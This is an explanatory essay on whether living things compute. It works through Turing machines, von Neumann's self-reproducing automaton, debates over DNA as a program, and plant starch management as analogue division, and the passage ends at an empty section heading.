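# Whether life is a computation

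## Turing machines, cells and the question

Theoretical biologists, philosophers and computer scientists debate whether a living thing, such as a bacterium, computes in the same literal sense as a pocket calculator, with its DNA as the program, or whether talk of cellular "programs" is only a handy way of describing chemistry. The question took its present shape in the mid-twentieth century, when mathematicians had an exact definition of computation and biologists learned that a gene is a long string of four kinds of chemical unit.

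Scholars disagree about whether life is a computation. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, suggests that computation may be the most fundamental aspect of life. He defines computation as any process that turns inputs into outputs and in which the information matters but the material does not. By that definition, a fly steering by sight and an embryo growing from a single cell both compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) notes that programs can model rivers, rocks and planetary systems, but that it does not follow that any of these computes. On the face of it, the entry adds, only a few special systems do. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen went further and denied that any computer could fully capture an organism.

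Nobody in this debate disputes how a cell makes a protein. They disagree about what it takes for a physical thing to compute, and about how much we can learn about a thing from a good model of it. Nearly everyone uses the same standard for computation, the Turing machine, which is an imaginary machine described in 1936.

### Turing's machine

In the 1930s a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by fixed rules. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to prove that no fixed procedure can determine, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To do this, he needed to know exactly what such a clerk could work out, so he reduced the clerk's work to its simplest steps.

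What was left is the Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, and each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which play the part of the clerk's state of mind. At each step the current state and the symbol under the head together settle what the machine writes in the square, whether the head moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state comes next. A finite table gives the answer for each case:

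δ(state, scanned symbol) = (symbol to write, move, next state)

That table is the whole program. Unlike any real device, the machine has a tape that never runs out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this idealisation is there so that a function does not count as uncomputable merely because someone ran short of paper or time. A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input.

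Here is a complete small machine that adds one to a binary number by carrying, as children learn to do with decimals. Starting from the right-hand end, it turns each 1 into a 0 and carries until it reaches a 0, which it turns into a 1 before stopping. Two working states are enough, and their names, "seek" and "carry", are arbitrary.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
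| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stay | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | stay | halt |

If the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the head starts on the leftmost digit in the state "seek", the run takes eight steps.

| Step | State | Square under the head | What happens | Tape afterwards |
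|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seek | first digit, 1 | move right | 1011 |
| 2 | seek | second digit, 0 | move right | 1011 |
| 3 | seek | third digit, 1 | move right | 1011 |
| 4 | seek | fourth digit, 1 | move right | 1011 |
| 5 | seek | blank past the end | move left, switch to "carry" | 1011 |
| 6 | carry | fourth digit, 1 | write 0, move left | 1010 |
| 7 | carry | third digit, 1 | write 0, move left | 1000 |
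| 8 | carry | second digit, 0 | write 1, halt | 1100 |

The tape ends with 1100, which is twelve. The machine didn't use the last rule in the table, which is for numbers like 111, where the carry runs past the left-hand end and the machine has to write a new 1 on a blank square, giving 1000. The six rules handle binary numbers of any length.

The rules in the table refer to two marks, not to numbers, so the machine adds one only for a user who reads the marks as binary digits in the usual way. If another user reads each 1 as zero and each 0 as one, the tape began as 0100, which is four, and ended as 0011, which is three. For that user, the same table, making the same moves, subtracts one (from any number above zero). What a device computes therefore depends on its encoding and decoding, the rules that match abstract symbols to physical states and physical states back to symbols. The designer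 of an adding machine chooses these rules, but a cell has no designer to choose them, and this is the source of much of the argument about whether life is a computation.

### Less memory, and all the memory one needs

A Turing machine that cannot write on its tape and reads each symbol only once, in order, is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states and no other memory, but it can still do a surprising amount. Akhlaghpour gives the example of finding the remainder when a number of any length is divided by seven, which takes seven states, one for each possible remainder. For each binary digit, the machine doubles the current remainder, adds the digit, and subtracts seven if the result is seven or more. Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, it passes through remainders 1, 2, 5 and 4, and four is the remainder when eleven is divided by seven.

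His example of a task beyond such machines is checking whether a string of opening and closing brackets balances. A machine with a hundred states cannot distinguish all 101 possible counts of opening brackets from zero to a hundred, so at least two counts must leave it in the same state. If enough closing brackets follow to balance one of those counts, the machine will give the same result for both strings, although only one balances. Adding states only raises the count at which this happens. A Turing machine can do the task by moving back and forth along its tape and crossing off brackets in pairs.

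Strictly speaking, every laptop and every cell is a finite-state machine, because its memory is limited. Applied that strictly, the distinction can't separate one real system from another. Akhlaghpour's more practical test is whether a system can add memory while it works, without any change to its rules. The six-rule adder can, but a fixed circuit of logic gates can't, because its wiring limits the length of input it can take. The circuit is therefore no more powerful than a look-up table.

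The adder does only one job, but Turing's larger discovery was that a single machine can do the job of any other. He first found a way to write any rule table as a string of letters. State number *i* becomes a D followed by *i* A's, and symbol number *j* becomes a D followed by *j* C's, with the blank as a bare D. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit gives 313325311. Encoding all of a machine's rules this way produces a single long number that can be written on a tape.

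Turing then described a machine that takes such a description on its tape and produces the same output as the machine described. It repeatedly looks up the current state and scanned symbol of the machine it is imitating, searches the description for the rule that fits, and copies out the next situation, changed as that rule requires. These steps only involve finding, comparing and copying strings of letters, which are simple jobs for a Turing machine. A machine or system is universal if it can carry out the work of any Turing machine in this way, given a suitable encoded program. The description serves both as a set of instructions to follow and as a string of letters to copy and compare. The mathematician John von Neumann later built his design for a self-reproducing machine on the same double use.

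People keep finding universality unexpectedly in systems whose memory can grow, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on.

### What no Turing machine can do

There are precisely defined tasks that no Turing machine can do. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, given the description of any Turing machine and an input, whether that machine will ever stop. Running the machine gives an answer only if it stops, because a machine that is still running after a million years may stop later.

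The proof that no machine can decide whether any given machine will halt is by contradiction. Suppose a machine H always gave the right answer. We could then use H to build another machine, D, which takes a machine's description and runs H to determine whether that machine would halt when given its own description as input. If H outputs yes, D loops for ever; if H outputs no, D halts. Now suppose D is given its own description. If D halts, H must have output no, which is wrong, and if D loops, H must have output yes, which is also wrong. So H cannot exist. Textbooks usually credit the halting problem to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces it to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing's own proof concerned machines that go on printing digits for ever.

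Most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are non-computable. Each Turing machine has a finite description, so all the machines can be put in a single infinite list. The functions cannot, because any such list leaves out more functions than it includes.

### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical form

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following a fixed procedure. A fixed procedure here is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could carry out in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity.

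The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong. Alonzo Church and others tried to define computability in quite different ways, and each definition picked out exactly the same functions as Turing's. Changes to the machine, such as extra tapes or a two-dimensional sheet in place of the tape, add nothing to what it can compute. Nobody has found a counterexample. Most logicians still do not regard the thesis as proved, because it equates an informal idea with a formal definition, and Turing himself thought that every argument for it was ultimately an appeal to intuition.

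Extending the argument from a clerk with a pencil to an organism requires the physical Church–Turing thesis, the stronger claim that no physical process goes beyond what a Turing machine can compute. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version in 1985. Many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a Turing machine works with discrete symbols, so the usual formulation today is only that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

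Logic alone cannot settle whether the physical thesis is true. Suppose a Turing machine took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, and kept halving the time for each later step. It would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds, and could solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines by running them and checking whether they halt. The idea contains no contradiction, so if such a device cannot exist, physics must rule it out. The physical thesis is therefore a claim about what the laws of nature happen to allow.

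Whether the thesis is true is an open question, according to its entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate, though nobody knows whether such conditions occur in nature. Radioactive decay poses a simpler difficulty. An observer could record a 1 for each second in which at least one atom in a sample decays and a 0 for each second in which none does. If the decays are truly random and the record goes on for ever, the chance that any Turing machine could print the same sequence is zero.

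The entry on physical computation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this as computing beyond Turing's limit, because nobody can use the sample to get the answer to a chosen question. It separates a bold form of the thesis, about everything that happens, from a modest form, about what people could in principle use a physical system to compute. The modest form is better supported, because every computing device anyone has built computes only what a Turing machine can. But the bold form often matters more for the question about life, which is often about whether a Turing machine could simulate everything a bacterium does rather than whether anyone could use the bacterium as a calculator.

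Church and Turing argued only about what people can calculate by rote, but writers on minds and brains have often applied their conclusions to physical systems without noticing the difference. The philosopher John Searle, for example, thought it followed trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer could simulate the brain. It does not follow, and the same mistake is just as easy to make about cells.

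### The molecules

DNA consists of two long strands wound around each other. Each strand is a chain of four kinds of unit, the bases A, C, G and T. A always sits opposite T, and C opposite G, so the sequence of either strand determines the other. A cell can therefore copy the whole molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each.

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and many genes specify a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, a single-stranded relative of DNA that has the base U in place of T. A ribosome, a large assembly of RNA and protein, attaches to the messenger RNA and moves along it three bases at a time. Each group of three is called a codon. In the standard genetic code, 61 of the 64 possible codons each specify one of twenty amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the other three mark the end of the chain. Small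 molecules called transfer RNAs match amino acids to codons. Each has three bases at one end that pair with a codon and carries the corresponding amino acid at the other. The ribosome links the amino acids in the order of the codons, and the finished chain folds into a protein.

The ribosome checks whether a transfer RNA fits the codon, but hardly checks which amino acid the transfer RNA carries. The pairing of amino acids with codons therefore depends on a separate set of enzymes that load the transfer RNAs beforehand. An enzyme is a molecule, usually a protein, that speeds up a particular chemical reaction without being used up. Metabolism is the network of such reactions by which a cell takes in material, extracts energy, and builds and replaces its parts. Those parts include the enzymes and ribosomes themselves, so the machinery that makes proteins depends on proteins it has made. Some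 critics of the comparison between cells and computers think this is the important difference, because a laptop does not manufacture its own processor.

Messenger RNA resembles Turing's tape in that a ribosome moves along its string of symbols by fixed rules. But the ribosome moves in only one direction and never writes on the messenger, so it resembles a finite-state machine with an output much more than a full Turing machine. Akhlaghpour thinks that cells may well contain a universal computer, but accepts that a molecular copy of Turing's universal machine would need enzymes that work in far more elaborate ways than the ribosome. Biologists' use of words such as code, messenger, transcription and translation does not settle the question, because whether those words are literally true is part of the dispute.

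### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls life computational may mean that a Turing machine can simulate an organism, that some parts of organisms compute, or that being alive is itself a computation. People often use evidence for one of these claims to argue for another.

Simulation is the easiest term to misread because it has two senses. A digital computer that simulates another computes the same function, whereas a computer that simulates the weather produces numbers that approximate what the air will do. A successful weather simulation shows that the air behaves regularly enough to predict, but leaves open whether the air computes anything. An exact simulation of every sugar molecule a yeast cell ferments would leave the same question open about the cell, and it would produce no alcohol. A universal Turing machine can calculate how a system of enzymes will behave, but it cannot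 perform the system's basic step, in which an enzyme binds its target.

Judging whether some parts of organisms compute requires an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation that it actually carries out. Nerve cells, or the machinery that switches genes on and off, could compute even if nothing else in the body does. That would be little evidence that the whole organism is a computation, since something can perform computations without being one, as an accountant does.

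The claim that being alive is itself a computation goes much further. If it is true, and the computation is of Turing's kind, then a universal machine with enough memory can carry it out, and a suitably programmed computer would be alive. Some people accept that conclusion, while others consider it reason enough to reject the premise. Rosen objected that something essential to an organism cannot be captured by any Turing machine, in which case being alive cannot be a Turing computation. A successful simulation would remove that objection, but it would not show that being alive is a computation, just as an accurate simulation of the solar system does not show that planetary motion is one.

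### Two directions of encoding

Much of the evidence in this dispute consists of encodings between molecules and symbols, and a great deal depends on which way they run.

A database can hold the genome of a gut bacterium as a string of a few million letters, and a biochemist can list the reactions of its metabolism as rules for turning some symbols into others. This shows that people can describe the molecules in symbols, which is useful and sometimes very hard. But people can describe almost anything orderly in symbols, as a surveyor does when recording a coastline as a list of coordinates.

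One can instead start from a Turing machine and look for molecules to carry out its steps. For the adder above, a chemist would decide in advance which strand stands for 1011 and how the strand marks the state and the position of the head, then find enzymes that make the six kinds of change in the table and no others. If the process ends with the strand that stands for 1100, and also produces the right strand for other numbers, the chemistry has done the adding. Because such an attempt can fail, its success shows that molecules can compute.

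Charles Bennett noticed in the 1970s that these chain molecules resemble Turing's tape, and he later proposed a Turing machine made of RNA or DNA. Paul Rothemund worked out a detailed design in which enzymes cut a loop of DNA and the cut ends rejoin in new arrangements. In the laboratory, researchers have used DNA to solve puzzles such as finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Akhlaghpour, who surveys this work, describes it as "design-oriented, not discovery-oriented". It shows what chemists could get nucleic acids to do. He thinks evolution may have produced a universal computer before chemists designed one, but in 2020 he knew of no natural system that anyone had shown to be universal.

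## The case that living things are computers

Akhlaghpour looked for a universal computer in the cell. Other scientists think this search is unnecessary because they consider the ordinary reading and copying of DNA to be computation already. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, calls DNA a program and says "that is literally the case". The argument goes back to a lecture that John von Neumann gave in 1948, five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

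### A machine that builds its own kind

Factories are usually more complicated than the things they make. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the published version of the lecture, von Neumann suggested that this is a rule for simple machines, which can probably make only machines simpler than themselves. But bacteria and rabbits produce offspring as complicated as themselves, so he reasoned that the rule must fail above some level of complexity. He wanted to know what a machine above that level would look like.

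John von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of machine parts float, of about a dozen kinds. He asked whether someone could assemble these parts into a machine that would then collect more of them and build an exact copy of itself. Much depends on the choice of parts, as he explained in lectures given in 1949 and published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). If each part can already do what a living organism does, the problem has been assumed away, and if the parts are single atoms, questions of physics obscure it.

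His machine has three components. The constructor, A, builds any machine from its description. The description is also a physical object, a chain of parts that serves the same purpose as Turing's tape. A can build machines larger than itself, because a larger machine has a longer description. The copier, B, copies any description without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs A and then B, puts the copy inside the new machine, and releases the new machine into the reservoir.

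Write D for the three components together, and d(X) for the description of a machine X. Then:

- A, given d(X), builds X.
- B, given d(X), builds another d(X).
- D, given d(X), builds X with d(X) inside it.

X can be any machine buildable from the parts, which is why the literature calls A a universal constructor. D can also be built from these parts, so when D is given d(D), it reproduces itself by building another D with d(D) inside it.

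It is easy to design such a machine badly. Suppose the description had to cover everything in the finished machine, the description included. It would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on for ever, like a painting of a room in which the same painting hangs. Von Neumann's d(D) covers A, B and C and leaves itself out. The offspring gets a description anyway, because B copies the parent's piece by piece, and B needs no description of a thing that it has in front of it. Nor is there a vicious circle, he pointed out. D can exist complete before anyone writes d(D), and putting d(D) inside D does not alter D. (Rosen thought that a different paradox remained.)

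So A follows the description as a set of instructions, while B just copies it. Von Neumann acknowledged that his principle was closely related to Turing's, except that his machine builds the machine described, whereas Turing's imitates it.

### Mutations

The design also explains how offspring can inherit a change. Von Neumann lengthened the description to cover another device, F, that plays no part in reproduction. The machine then makes F as well as reproducing, much as a cell copies a gene and also uses it to make a particular enzyme.

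Suppose B makes a mistake copying the part of the description that covers F, so that the offspring receives d(D+F′) instead of d(D+F). A, B and C still work, so the offspring reproduces normally, but it and all its descendants make F′ instead of F. If the mistake is in the part that covers A, B or C, the line will usually die out. Damage to a finished F is not inherited, because the next generation is built from the description, which the damage has not changed.

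Von Neumann thus derived mutations, some lethal and some harmless, from logic alone. But he thought the comparison with biology had a limit, because a real gene probably contains only general cues rather than a complete description of what it helps to build.

### Running the design

Nobody built the reservoir. To work out the details, von Neumann moved the problem to a cellular automaton, a grid of squares (or "cells") like the one in the Game of Life. Each square is in one of 29 states, and all the squares change together by one rule, which sets a square's next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. He died before finishing the design. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working version in 1994, with three extra states that let signals cross one another. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) describes it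 part by part.

In this version, the machine uses its description both as data to copy and as instructions to follow. The tape is a row of 1s and 0s, and the machine runs along it several times. In the copying phase, it reads the digits one at a time, writing a 1 on the new tape for each 1 and leaving a square blank for each 0. In the building phase, it reads the same digits in groups of five, and each group is a command. Most groups set the state of one square in the new machine. The group 11001 moves the machine's writing arm one square to the right, though in the copying phase the machine only duplicates its five digits. The group 11011 switches the machine from one phase to the next. When the new body is complete, the arm sends a pulse into it to start it up.

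According to Agüera y Arcas, the machine's body takes up 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315, or about 23 squares of tape for each square of body. One cycle of reproduction takes 63 billion steps. He describes the clone appearing on a screen in 1994, but that seems too early. The demonstration that Pesavento published with his article built a simple loop in 449,127 steps, and he said a full self-copy would take too long to simulate there. At a thousand steps a second, it would take two years. Programmers have since found much faster methods, and a desktop computer can now run the whole cycle in minutes, which shows that the logic of the design works. Golly, a program for exploring cellular automata, includes the 1994 design and a complete self-replicating machine in von Neumann's original 29-state grid.

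### From the design to the cell

Sydney Brenner, one of the biologists who discovered messenger RNA, argued in *Nature* in 2012 that living organisms are probably the best examples of Turing's and von Neumann's machines. His reason was that nothing else so complicated contains a description of itself. He thought any theory of biology had to centre on this idea of the gene as a symbolic description of the organism.

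Brenner wanted above all to separate the description from the machinery that carries it out. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written in 1944 that chromosomes, the structures that carry a cell's DNA, were architect's plan and builder's craft in one. Brenner called this a mistake, because chromosomes contain a plan of the builders but not the builders themselves. He admired von Neumann for getting this right, and in an interview for Web of Stories he went through the constructor, the copier and the control mechanism. On this view, biologists who have a complete genome sequence still have most of their work to do, because they must find out how the constructor operates.

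In *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas matches parts of the cell to the parts of von Neumann's design. DNA is the tape, DNA polymerase (the enzyme that duplicates DNA) is the copier, and the ribosome is the constructor. As in von Neumann's design, the tape holds the instructions for building the copier and the constructor, because ribosomes make the proteins in both by following sequences in the DNA.

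He knows that laptops don't work this way. A human body has something like 300 quintillion ribosomes, all running at once, and heat jostles them, so each movement is partly random. In his view these are differences of design. Plenty of ordinary algorithms use random numbers, and Turing wanted a random-number instruction in the Ferranti Mark I, an early computer he helped design. Modern computers do much of their work in parallel. Computer scientists have also shown that computers of very different designs are equivalent. He is right that a noisy, crowded, wet device could be a computer, since nothing in Turing's definition rules it out. But the equivalence holds only among universal machines, so it can't show that a ribosome is one.

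Genome transplantation is the most striking experimental evidence for the literal view. Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into a living bacterium of another species, and the bacterium grew into a colony that contained only the synthetic DNA. Tlusty and Fourmentin compare such experiments to moving software to another computer. In von Neumann's terms, the team replaced the tape, and the existing constructor followed the new one. It is hard to see how this could work unless the genome is separable from the machinery and the machinery reads it in a standard way. The transplant is good evidence for a separable set of instructions, but it leaves open whether following them amounts to computing. A player piano also plays whatever roll its owner puts in, and few people would call it a computer.

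*From chemical metabolism to life*, a paper on the origin of the genetic code, accepts that cells, like Turing machines, consist of a machine and a string of symbols that controls it. But it calls the word "program" somewhat misleading, because the word suggests that something outside the cell has to give the order to begin.

The ribosome is also only a loose match for von Neumann's constructor, A. The constructor builds the whole of the next machine, but a ribosome makes only proteins. Other enzymes make the cell's RNA, including the RNA that forms much of the ribosome, and still others make its membranes. A bacterium reproduces by growing and splitting rather than by building its offspring from nothing, so each daughter inherits working ribosomes and finished membrane. If anything in biology is a constructor, it is the cell as a whole, which is roughly where Brenner located the constructor.

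### What von Neumann did and did not prove

Agüera y Arcas goes further, writing in *Origins* that "reproduction requires computation" and that von Neumann's work shows life could evolve only in a universe whose laws allow computation. If he is right, every organism on any planet must be a computer.

He argues that a crystal can reproduce by acting as a template on which more of the same crystal forms, but a machine with internal parts can't be its own template. So it needs a tape of instructions, with one machine (A) to follow the tape and another (B) to copy it. These machines have to work through their instructions in a loop and do different things in different cases. For example, if the next codon is CGA, the machine adds the amino acid arginine, and if it is UAG, it stops. He concludes that A and B are Turing machines.

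That conclusion is too strong, because the seven-state machine that finds remainders does all this too, and it is only a finite-state machine. Pesavento observes that his constructor, unlike a Turing machine, never uses its tape for working notes. It has to restore each digit after reading it, so the tape is in effect read-only. He also reports that von Neumann, who showed how to embed a Turing machine in his grid, said that a universal constructor doesn't need to contain one. One can still call any finite-state machine, even a coin-operated turnstile, a Turing machine that never writes anything down.

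The larger gap is that von Neumann showed that a machine can reproduce by this method but gave no argument that every possible replicator has to use it. Rocha points out in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that von Neumann said clearly that his scheme was not the simplest way to replicate. Pesavento credits Christopher Langton with showing, in the 1980s, that a pattern can reproduce without being a universal constructor. The grid doesn't help establish the claim about other universes either. Its rules allow both computation and reproduction, so it can't show whether things could reproduce in a world without computation.

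I think a defender can hold a more modest claim, that we should expect anything that evolves as freely as life does to carry a coded description of itself. A crystal passes on very little besides more crystal, but a machine that carries its own description can pass on any change that a copying error makes to the description, including changes that make its descendants more complicated. According to Rocha, this was von Neumann's real interest, and Agüera y Arcas makes the point as well. Von Neumann qualified his remarks about the threshold of complexity with "probably", so the argument is not a theorem, but it is still a powerful reason to expect such a code. However, a code need not be a computation, as a player-piano roll shows.

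### Is building a kind of computing?

Von Neumann did not think living things were computers, or at least he kept the two apart. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he wrote that Turing's machines are purely computing machines whose output is a piece of tape. He needed machines whose output is other machines, and he presented this as a broadening of Turing's theory. In the 1949 lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he said more bluntly that a computing machine produces no medium and only modifies one completely different from itself, such as punched tape, while a constructor picks up parts and assembles them into something of its own kind.

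On the grid this distinction nearly disappears. The state of a square is a symbol, the new machine is a pattern of symbols, and a Turing machine could work out every step. Pesavento therefore allows that we can think of the tape as a program and the new machine as its output. He then withdraws the comparison because the new machine, unlike a calculator's answer, is the same kind of thing as the machine that produced it and can act on that machine.

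Away from the grid, computing and building are fully distinct again. Akhlaghpour's definition, under which the information matters in a computation and the material does not, is a fair test of the difference. The ribosome's choice of the next amino acid counts as computation, because a device that strung coloured beads according to the same table of codons would be doing the same job. The finished enzyme does not count, because the cell needs it to digest things, and a string of beads in the same order could not do that. Similarly, a 3D printer's processor computes when it turns a file into a list of movements, but its nozzle is not computing when it lays down plastic. The ribosome does both jobs in a single motion, which may be why people so easily mistake one for the other.

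A cell that builds physical things can still be computing, since every real computer also produces something physical, such as ink or light. But this doesn't show that building is only computing. A computer's answer is the same in ink or in light, whereas a cell would die if its amino acids were replaced with beads.

### The replies to Brenner

František Baluška, a cell biologist at Bonn, and the philosopher Guenther Witzany answered Brenner twice. In *EMBO Reports* in 2012, they called the machine metaphor for living organisms outdated. In *At the dawn of a new revolution in life sciences* (2013), they argued that cells reproduce but no one had observed a self-reproducing machine in 80 years, and that an artificial one is impossible in principle. *Self-empowerment of life through RNA networks, cells and viruses* repeated in 2023 that nobody had built or seen such a machine.

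This is close to the truth about engineering. *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph on the moon* was written by people who want to build a physical self-replicator, and it concedes that no engineered machine can yet replicate itself as organisms do. The machines in Golly reproduce only as patterns on a grid. Lionel Penrose, Homer Jacobson and others did build physical devices in the 1950s, and Taylor and Dorin trace their history in *From Idea to Reality*. Penrose used shaped blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pair when he shook them, and Jacobson used model railway carriages. A critic can fairly discount these devices by von Neumann's own standard, since a ready-made railway carriage is a very large part to start from.

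The claim of impossibility is much weaker. Von Neumann's design contains no contradiction, and programs now run it from start to finish, so any obstacle must come from physics or chemistry. The 2013 article doesn't identify the obstacle and only refers the reader to the 2012 reply. The objection also fails to address Brenner's claim, which was that cells are self-reproducing machines, not that engineers had built one. If he was right, such machines are common. Contrasting machines that can't reproduce with cells that can assumes that cells are not machines, which is the point in dispute.

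Baluška and Witzany's better argument is that one stretch of DNA can have different and even contradictory meanings depending on context. They direct it, in *Life is more than a computer running DNA software* (2014), at Venter, who had called life a "DNA software system". A cell can attach chemical marks to its DNA that change which genes it uses, cut and rejoin an RNA copy in several ways, and alter single letters of that copy. All of this varies with the cell's circumstances while the DNA sequence stays the same. *Self-empowerment of life* adds that an expression in a formal language, the kind that controls Turing's and von Neumann's machines, has the same meaning in every context.

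The biology is sound, but it doesn't distinguish cells from Turing machines. Even the little machine that adds one to a binary number treats a 1 differently in its two working states, and any interesting program behaves this way. The argument does undermine the idea that the DNA sequence alone determines what a cell will do, and with it the slogan that DNA is the program, if that means the whole program. This is a problem for Venter, but much less so for Brenner, who insisted that the constructor lies outside the DNA. Von Neumann had already guessed that genes contain only cues.

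Baluška and Witzany also say that cells produce new, coherent sequences of DNA and RNA by a process for which nobody could write an algorithm. Proving this would refute the literal view, but they offer no proof, and the obvious reply is that a program can vary a sequence at random and keep the versions that work. *Bacteria as computers making computers*, a review that takes the literal side, even treats unpredictability as a mark of computation, since a machine can follow its rules exactly and still produce something new.

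Pesavento, who got the design to run, makes a more telling criticism. He warns that von Neumann's machines are poor models of living beings because they are rigidly deterministic and do not tolerate faults. Von Neumann had seen the problem in 1949. Computers then stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it, and he thought an organism that worked this way would not last a millisecond. In the lectures published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he said that organisms carry on and block off or work around whatever has gone wrong. He also thought the human body was only partly digital. Nerves send all-or-nothing pulses, but many of the pulses end at a muscle or a gland, where the effect depends on how much of a chemical there is and how fast it spreads.

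## The case that life computes, but not as a Turing machine does

Von Neumann's remark about muscles and glands points to a problem with using the Turing machine as the standard for life, since a Turing machine works only with separate symbols and not with amounts. Some scientists therefore describe life as computation without using that standard. Some of them claim only that organisms compute in a different way, as a slide rule works differently from a pocket calculator. Others claim that organisms can do things no Turing machine can, but the evidence for this much stronger claim is far weaker.

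### Arithmetic in a leaf

An analogue computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage, instead of by a string of digits. To add two numbers, an engineer can join two electric currents, and the combined current is the sum. The connections between the machine's parts determine what it calculates, so it has no list of instructions.

Concentrations of molecules can play the same role as currents. Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that biologists use as a standard laboratory plant, seems to use them to do arithmetic division. Its leaves store starch by day and break it down at night. The plant starves if it runs out before dawn and grows less if it leaves too much unused. With twelve hours of light and twelve of darkness, it breaks down its starch at a steady rate and has used about 95% of it by dawn.

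Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, changed the conditions without warning. They brought darkness four hours early or four hours late, and in another experiment they dimmed the daylight so that the plants had only half the usual starch at dusk. Each time the starch fell at a new steady rate and had almost run out by the usual time of dawn. The plants behaved as if they were following this rule:

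rate of breakdown = starch remaining ÷ time left until expected dawn

Suppose a leaf makes one unit of starch an hour. After a normal 12-hour day, it has 12 units to last 12 hours, so it can use one unit an hour. If darkness falls after only 8 hours, it has 8 units to last 16 hours, so it must slow to half a unit an hour.

The experimenters also interrupted the night with five hours of light. By the time darkness returned, the plants had rebuilt nearly a full day's starch and had only five hours left until dawn. They broke it down faster than before the interruption, so the leaf cannot set the rate only once, at dusk.

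Scialdone and colleagues suggest that two kinds of molecule do the division. The concentration of one, S, follows the amount of starch, and the concentration of the other, T, follows the time left until dawn, which the plant's internal clock supplies. S molecules attach to the starch grain and allow enzymes to break it down, while T molecules knock them off again. In a simplified version, S molecules attach at a rate a[S] and leave at a rate bB[T], where B is the number attached, a and b are constants, and square brackets mean concentration. The number attached settles where the two rates are equal:

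a[S] = bB[T], so B = (a/b) × [S]/[T]

Since the starch breaks down faster when more S is attached, the rate is proportional to starch divided by time.

A mutant with a fast internal clock gives better evidence that the leaf computes than a good fit to a formula, which does not show this by itself. The mutant runs out of starch about 21 hours after dawn instead of 24. When darkness came early, it slowed its starch breakdown as a normal plant would, and again ran out at about 21 hours. It divided correctly but used the wrong time, as one would expect if something in the leaf stands for the time until dawn.

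S and T are hypothetical, which weakens the case. *How plants manage food reserves at night* (Scialdone and Howard, 2015) reported that nobody had identified either. In 2022, *Rising rates of starch degradation during daytime* found that starch breakdown in daylight also largely follows the division rule, but *The circadian clock mutant lhy cca1 elf3 paces starch mobilization to dawn*, from the same year, could not distinguish between division and a rival model in which the plant regulates its sugar supply. If the rival model is right, the leaf may get the result of a division without containing anything that represents the two numbers.

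### Organisms as analogue computers

In their part of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, November 2026), Frank Delvigne, Alex Fedorec and Daniel Garza argue that living systems are "a distinct class of analog computers". Like electronic analog computers, organisms have special-purpose parts that work on continuous quantities, such as concentrations and the length of a signal. Organisms are distinct because these parts evolved, can evolve further and can copy themselves.

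Cells can do arithmetic. If two genes independently make the same protein, and the cell removes it at a rate proportional to the amount present, the protein's concentration settles at the sum of the concentrations each gene would produce alone. Two kinds of molecule that bind when they meet do so at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations, which is a form of multiplication.

But the three biologists define computation much more broadly than arithmetic. For them, it happens whenever a living system uses inputs such as temperature or pressure to produce outputs such as growth, movement or death. They write the relation, in essence, as

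output ~ P<sub>θ</sub>(input, internal state)

which means that the input and the internal state together set the probability of each output, and θ stands for everything about the organism that shapes this relation. They call the computation weak if θ stays fixed and strong if θ changes along the way, as it does over generations of evolution.

This definition seems to cover everything an organism does. Even a tomato plant's death from frost counts as a computation, with temperature as the input and death as the output. The formula also fits a stone, which expands by an amount that depends on the heat it receives and its current temperature. Only the words "living system" exclude it. The leaf is a more convincing computer than the definition requires, because its answer can be wrong.

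Even a wholly analogue organism need not be able to compute more than a Turing machine can. Elsewhere in the same article, Olivier Bournez explains what is known about an idealised analogue computer that Claude Shannon described in 1941, made of units that add, multiply and integrate (keep a running total over time). If the machine is allowed to get closer to its answer the longer it runs, the functions it can compute over any bounded range of inputs are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute to any desired accuracy.

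### Many parts, noise and no final answer

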